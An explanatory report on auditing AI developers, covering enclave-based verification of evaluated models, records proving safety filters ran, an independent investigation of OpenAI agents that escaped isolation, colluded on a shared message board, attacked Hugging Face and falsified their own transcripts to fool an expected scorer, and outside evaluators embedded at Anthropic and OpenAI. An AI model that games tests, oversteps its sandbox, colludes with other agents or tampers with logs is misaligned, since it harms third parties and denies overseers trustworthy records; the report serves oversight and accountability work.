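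If LMArena had been able to use such a system, the score of 1417 would have come with the hash of the experimental version, which would not have matched the hash of the downloadable Maverick.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. This kind of enclave runs on CPUs and has limited memory, so they used a quantized version of the model with 4-bit weights. For comparison, they ran the same version on CPUs outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

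| | In the enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers to provocative prompts | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At that speed, a 600-token answer would take more than five minutes in the enclave and three seconds on the graphics chip. The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times the graphics chip's, but its figures show that this ratio is for ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

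The design also lets a developer test a small quantized version of a model and deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the quantized version was made from the full one, but the two can behave differently. In the prototype, the quantized model's accuracy was about seven percentage points lower, although differences in setup may explain part of that. Customers would at least know that the score came from a different version, which Maverick's users did not know.

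Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the enclave, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found attacks on several other makers' enclaves. Customers might also want to check Amazon's own hosting service, which had three failures in Gao and colleagues' test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose whose signature to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test.

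### Showing that the safeguards were on

All of these methods identify the model, but many safeguards are separate programs that run alongside it. With Llama 4, Meta offered Llama Guard, which checks prompts and answers against a developer's rules, and Prompt Guard, which looks for jailbreaks. A hosting company could run the exact weights that Meta published without either program and still pass every test described above.

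In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the provider cannot read its customers' questions, so it could not monitor them for misuse from outside the enclave. It could put a filter inside the enclave and have the signed statement cover the filter's code and settings. Each customer could then confirm that the filter had screened their own question. But safeguards against misuse are mostly meant to stop other customers, and someone who wanted help with a weapon would be unlikely to report that the filter was missing.

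Special hardware might solve this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that would run a model only with the required safeguards in place. A developer could encrypt its weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. The chips could not control a copy of the weights that had already left them.

Until they exist, a negative claim such as "no request went unfiltered" still needs complete records. An auditor would need at least:

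- a log of every request, with the model that answered, the version of the filter that screened it and what the filter decided
- a count of requests from a separate source, such as a network tap
- a list of everyone exempt from the normal filter, including staff and business customers, and who approved each exemption
- a history of changes to the filter's settings, with hashes that an outside party received at the time

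Suppose the tap counted 50 million requests in a month and the filter's log contains 49.5 million. If approved exemptions account for 400,000 of the missing requests, the developer has to explain the other 100,000. The log could hold hashes instead of the customers' words, so the auditor could compare the counts without reading their conversations.

A log can show that a filter ran, but not that it worked. The auditor would also have to send, without warning, prompts the filter should block, using the settings of accounts drawn at random from the full customer list. If 1 percent of accounts had no working filter, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. An auditor who instead signed up for 300 new accounts would test only the settings new customers get, and would miss a large client with a private exemption.

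Monitoring and access rules depend more on people. Software may flag a suspicious conversation within seconds, but the alert does little if nobody reviews it for weeks. Some of the Commerce Department's chip inspections waited that long for a rating. An auditor could plant suspicious conversations and time the response, or check how long old alerts have been open. For a model available only to approved users, the auditor could ask for the documents behind a sample of approvals. These checks require access to customer lists, live settings and staff.

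## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

AI developers rarely let outsiders read their internal records and question their staff. OpenAI allowed both in summer 2026, after its AI agents broke into another company's computers. It invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and were unusually open about the weaknesses of their evidence.

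On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and while looking for ways to cheat they found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. On 11 July some of them found a way into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently hoping to learn how the test would score them. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 95 percent of the agents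 ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent had first gained administrator access to the package store on the starting date, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on the final one. The terms did not let the investigators check whether anything similar had happened earlier. They had seven questions to answer:

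- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and the extent of the security damage. They also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

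METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. In return, the report would open with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge. According to the published statement, it had not. The terms were public, which Brundage and colleagues complain is rare.

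### What the investigators saw

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Their main evidence was the message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries (mostly fragments of files) |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million |
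| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The same 1.2 million |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader search, but said they could continue without it if their report explained what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting the remaining transcripts would take much longer. During the second visit the investigators took a random sample of messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They could find the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

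The larger set changed the findings. A report written after the two days originally planned would have left out two facts. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. They also found out that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that had been giving many of the others their assignments.

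The investigators then repeated the sampling test with 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent in the set, but could not place the last one. With one miss in a sample of 100, the true gap could be nearly 5 percent. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the board's activity. Because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the test would detect an agent missing from only the transcripts, but not one missing from both.

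OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could run its models, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and let them question nine of its researchers. But there was a good deal they never saw:

- the research model in operation, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the attack
- OpenAI's computer systems, which they could not search directly
- transcripts from before 7 July, apart from one they asked for
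- messages from before 6 July, which OpenAI erased when it replaced the package store
- transcripts of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the 1,300 or so transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent had made the record show something other than what happened. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". To get the figure, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for tampering, then followed up the results. The search missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the message board, so the true share is probably higher.

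The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the test's scoring program, which they expected to check their transcripts for evidence of cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

The main account of the attack is still credible because it doesn't depend on any one transcript. Hundreds of transcripts record the same events, and the agents also described the attack in messages to each other. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. Hugging Face's own investigators separately reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

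It is harder to be sure that no agent falsified anything more serious. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had succeeded, they would expect to find some partly successful attempts as well. That is reasonable, but fully successful tampering might leave no evidence.

Agents could have deleted or changed messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator access to the machines that held it. The investigators think this is unlikely because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and the agents had little reason to tamper with them.

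Hashes held by an outside party, as in the proposals for compute records, could have shown whether anyone edited the board before OpenAI copied it. They would not have exposed the falsified transcripts, because those entries were already false when OpenAI's system recorded them.

### Asking GPT-5.6 Sol about its own conduct

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person working full-time would need about five weeks to read a five-million-token transcript, so the three investigators left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check.

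They caught some serious mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, if that term applies to a model. Copies of it had taken part in the attack and cooperated with other agents in work they knew was off limits. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, and thought that reading so many examples of agents colluding might encourage it to lie. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have spotted any.

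The most reliable findings are those the investigators could check by other means. They read many of the messages and parts of the transcripts themselves, so there is little doubt that the agents cooperated and knew the attack was outside their task. They also compared a sample of their reconstructed times with exact times from OpenAI, and these matched to within a few minutes. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from Sol's classification, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that hundreds took part.

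The findings about what agents seldom did are the weakest, because the investigators had no good way to find out whether Sol had overlooked or concealed other cases. Sol's searches found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so, and very little reasoning about how to deceive people.

Sol also labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, based on their written reasoning. It labeled about 60 percent as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after the solutions. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than actions alone. But they had no time to check Sol's labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart.

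Repeating some of the searches with another developer's model would have helped, since that model would be less likely to share Sol's blind spots. OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Relying on OpenAI for the evidence

Hugging Face had records of what happened on its own systems, but only OpenAI had the full set of transcripts and messages. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw nothing to suggest otherwise. They had to accept OpenAI's word on several other points, including that they had seen everything critical that happened between 26 June and 6 July, and that OpenAI never meant to release the research model.

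This matters less for findings that embarrass OpenAI. The company had little to gain by inventing transcripts in which hundreds of its agents attack another company, and Hugging Face could have contradicted them. OpenAI's assurances about what the missing records contain deserve more caution, because they favour the company and nobody else can check them.

OpenAI seems to have had a good reason for erasing the early messages. It was closing the security hole that had given an agent administrator access, which involved starting again with an empty package store. But it could have copied the old store first, as a forensic team normally would. Without those messages, outsiders can't tell how much the agents had worked out before the test began.

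### Two reports on 26 August

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covered several subjects that the investigators' terms excluded, such as the damage to its research systems and its plans for better safeguards. The planned safeguards included more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.

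The two reports agree that the research model was mainly responsible and that agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because both draw on OpenAI's records and OpenAI used the investigators' work in writing its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so readers have only OpenAI's word for most of what it wrote about its safeguards.

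China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. This could easily mislead, because OpenAI presumably meant its own customers. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

OpenAI also commented on several drafts of the investigators' report. In October Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The investigators give the same account and say they made those edits themselves. OpenAI directly redacted other material, for example details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of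 the others and marked the paraphrases.

The arrangement also made the report harder to write. The investigators drafted much of it away from OpenAI's offices and couldn't look anything up while they were there. In a few places they admit they lost track of which agent had written a passage, or could not confirm that an agent had carried out its plan.

### Was the inquiry independent?

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". She was talking about AI evaluation in general, but the terms of this inquiry support her point. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, supplied the evidence and could redact the result. The questions also needed its approval, and they did not cover whether its safeguards had been adequate.

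A footnote by Wijk and colleagues is the strongest evidence that these pressures had some effect. Although METR refused payment, it still depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their main claims.

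In OpenAI's defence, it let the investigators in voluntarily, when it could have published only its own report. It also extended the visits, handed over more than a thousand transcripts and helped to test whether the transcripts were complete. The investigators published findings that were bad for OpenAI, and their main conclusions did not change after OpenAI reviewed them. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent.

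The word "independent" in the report's title fairly describes the answers but not the choice of questions. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the inquiry would probably score 2 for control over the auditor, but no more than 1 for shared AI components or for the evidence. Better publication terms would not have fixed those two weaknesses. Evaluators and AI companies have since been negotiating publication rights for longer-term access.

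### What METR wanted from an investigation

Shortly before the work at OpenAI began, METR published a proposal that AI companies keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents seriously misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. In May, it had counted 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, based partly on information from four large developers.

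According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, a root-cause investigation should establish what the agents did and why, then look for the cause in their training. Investigators would check whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. The investigators at OpenAI had only part of the access they would need to do this.

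| What METR proposed | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Most of the activity from 7 to 13 July, and very little from before or after |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the terms |
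| Remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes | Outside the terms |
| Assess the planned remedies | Outside the terms |

Because of this gap, an obvious lead went unexplored. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why the agents followed orders from strangers on a message board. If so, better isolation would make another attack harder but would not remove the agents' tendency to follow such orders. Investigators could test this explanation by training similar models with and without the collaboration exercises and putting them in the same situation.

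METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits the description of that narrower investigation, but only if someone carries out the full one afterwards. OpenAI would have to keep the model, its training data and the remaining logs until then.

### California's power to demand answers

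A state can investigate without the company's agreement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. A subpoena is a legal order to provide evidence, and a court can punish a company that refuses. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, not limited to one attack or period.

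On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. METR and Redwood could not have found this discrepancy, because their terms excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

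IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The two counts may use different definitions, and OpenAI may have volunteered the higher figure rather than produced it in response to the subpoena. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has. In its response to the lawsuit, quoted by the Associated Press, it cited the "detailed technical and independent reports" published since the attack as evidence of its openness. The investigators' report supports OpenAI's claim of openness, but it can't be used to rebut the claim that the company's safeguards were inadequate, because OpenAI had excluded that question from the investigation's terms.

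The lawsuit could have much larger consequences than a critical report. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000, about what the investigators spent on computing credits. A court might count violations differently, and the orders to change its practices would matter far more to OpenAI.

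The state is not a neutral auditor, even with compulsory powers. Bonta is now trying to win a case, and his complaint presents the evidence that helps him. The process is also slow. METR and Redwood began work eight days after OpenAI's announcement, while the subpoena came ten weeks after it. State lawyers would need technical experts, and probably AI models, to understand the transcripts. A subpoena also can't recover the messages OpenAI erased on 6 July.

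## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR and Redwood entered OpenAI only after its agents had attacked another company, and they stayed six days. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company for longer, without waiting for an incident. Anthropic gave a small METR team nearly the same access as its own staff and gave up the right to block the team's reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on narrower terms, and critics say it has not kept a promise its chief executive made in September.

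METR had already tried a lighter arrangement with several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It wanted to know whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR reported that, apart from removals noted in the text, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

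METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. When Anthropic was about to revise its February 2026 report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could therefore see what had changed, which they can't do with the drafts of the Hugging Face report.

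Evaluators who work this way have to know what to ask for. If nobody mentions a failed test, they are unlikely to request its results. Someone who works in the office and talks to the engineers every day is more likely to hear about it.

### Two pledges and five conditions

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress. The first step in his plan was to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Reuters reported that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

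Neither pledge had detailed terms. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for AI evaluations, proposed some in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed at first, and more than 200 had done so by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. The letter sets five conditions:

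1. **Independence.** The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. No payment depends on the findings, and the evaluator has full editorial control.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Several organisations take part, and they may say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company has a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
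4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company doesn't sue evaluators for an unflattering report, and their funding continues after one.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, except customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and can talk to staff one-on-one.

The letter offers AEF-1, the forum's own standard, as an example of how to write such conditions into agreed terms, and lists METR's Frontier Risk Report among the standard's early uses. Some signatories work for organisations that carry out these evaluations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and would benefit if every developer had to invite them in. But the conditions would also restrict evaluators. For example, an organisation that sold a developer other services would have to give up either those services or the evaluations.

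### The dispute over publication

By early October the companies were asking for much more control than the pledges had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators at work, and another would have stopped anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

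Leaks are a reasonable concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. An evaluator with offices at two leading AI companies would be a more attractive target.

Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

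A right to redact confidential information can give a company a great deal of control over a report if "confidential" covers everything the company hasn't published. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If that contract defined "confidential" so broadly, the developer could control what the report disclosed without a separate right to approve it.

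In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring its AI agents. Under the terms they accepted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, although they said they expected more transparency in future.

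On 14 October METR published its own proposal. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from a few categories. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it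 doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

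METR is the only organisation in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. It makes sense to start a new partner with limited access, but this gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, which decides whether it moves up a tier. A rule that promoted evaluators for accuracy and good security, as judged by someone outside Anthropic, would weaken that incentive.

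METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The restriction on architecture could stop METR from checking a claim about compute. The calculation that tested DeepSeek's training figures, for example, needed the number of weights the model uses for each token. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share architecture after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

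Keeping customer data private is easier to defend, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows it. But an evaluator needs a full list of accounts to check for private exemptions from a safety filter. Anthropic could replace customers' names with codes so that METR could draw a random sample without learning who the customers are.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A bigger difference is that Anthropic invited METR and could presumably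 end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

The METR team at Anthropic also cannot share what it learns with other METR staff, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents METR's team at OpenAI from warning that Anthropic had the same problem and missed it.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sued the company the same day, but the lawsuit itself did not prompt the agreements, because Transluce had published its own terms three days earlier. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which it had signed in September.

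The four organisations have different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six that will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.
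- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, and will also publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, since OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the recent takeover talks make it an awkward choice to judge OpenAI.

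Two of the four claims Apollo will test are about past events. One is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and the other is that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. Like other negative claims, the second needs complete records to support it. Apollo will see selected models and relevant training data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. If Apollo finds no subversion, its result will cover only the records it saw. Its reports are to list the questions it could not assess.

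METR may similarly have to take OpenAI's word that no other run was larger than the chosen one, because the access OpenAI describes covers only that run. Within it, METR can set its own priorities and will see saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. A log of how much compute each run used would let METR check whether any other run was larger.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. Under this rule, it could not have published results about the unreleased model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board could still learn of such findings.

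OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures, and give the company time to respond to problems before publication. This disclosure period comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company first and waits for a fix. In its September principles, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

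Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, which no attacker could use. A fixed maximum delay would help in both cases, because without one the company could postpone an embarrassing report by working slowly on the fix.

### What employees may tell the assessors

OpenAI controls which employees some of the assessors can speak to. Apollo has a list of approved contacts. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could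 read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo also needs an attestation before it can publish something it learned only from an employee. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in September, Apollo can report this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say that the company refused an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it may not publish the engineer's remark.

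The rule prevents a misunderstanding in an informal conversation from becoming a published finding, and it produces formal statements that outsiders can later hold OpenAI to. But asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard and may make it easy to guess who said it. Employees who know this may say less. Apollo could reduce the risk by requesting the logs for the whole autumn instead of asking about two weeks in September.

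### Comparing the terms with the letter

The table compares the public terms of the two arrangements with the forum's five conditions.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR controls its findings, and Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in it | Transluce takes no payment and controls its text, but OpenAI approves its staff; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
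| Different viewpoints | Only METR has the highest level of access; SecureBio and Accenture have less | Four organisations with different tasks and terms |
| Transparency | METR may publish without approval and dispute redactions in public | Assessors publish after redaction; Transluce must leave out internal-only models but can go directly to a board committee |
| Protection from retaliation | METR may criticise redactions | Transluce may appeal to executives and the board committee |
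| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and staff contacts; no Slack |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what was called for in the letter on access and publication. OpenAI's is closer on the number of organisations, but they may have little chance to disagree if each studies a different subject. The terms with Transluce also include the direct contact with the board called for in the letter.

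Both arrangements protect evaluators least against retaliation. METR can complain about a redaction and Transluce can appeal to a committee, but neither right obliges the company to invite the evaluator back. The August investigators admitted that they wrote their report partly with an eye to not discouraging future invitations. A guaranteed term, such as two years of access that the company could end only for a security breach, would protect evaluators more than a right to complain.

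### What a redaction can take away

A redaction can leave every remaining sentence of a report true and still prevent readers from judging its conclusion. Suppose an evaluator tests a company's monitoring system by planting 200 forbidden actions among the work of its AI agents. The system catches 190, and the evaluator concludes that it detects 95 percent of forbidden actions. The full report breaks the result down:

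| Where the agent acted | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| An internal tool for changing access permissions | 12 | 2 |
| Everywhere else | 188 | 188 |

The company asks the evaluator to remove the breakdown because an attacker could use it to find where the system is weak. That is a legitimate security reason, and the 95 percent figure stays in the report. But without the breakdown, readers don't know that the monitor misses five out of six forbidden actions in the tool that an agent could use to give itself more power, so they might trust the monitor with the work it handles worst.

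Apollo's terms allow this kind of redaction. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. In the example, it could write that performance was much worse in one sensitive area, which would warn readers without naming the tool. METR could do the same at Anthropic and add that it considered the redaction excessive.

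Evidence can also be missing from a report that has no redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey about how the company used its models. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. Readers could not check the company's summary, or METR's opinion of it, against the original results.

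A temporary redaction would do less harm. The evaluator could give the company three months to fix the monitor, then publish the breakdown. If it also published a hash of the full report on the first day, anyone could later confirm that the released version was the original.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says that its access to OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This is better evidence than an outside critic's opinion, because Transluce knows what access it has and has reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR's alignment assessment will also be narrower than METR wanted. In its October proposal, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that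 its plan was "less expansive".

Mowshowitz argues that the programme is welcome, with credible partners and useful questions, but does not meet Altman's commitment. He hopes it will lead to something closer to that commitment. His assessment seems fair. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

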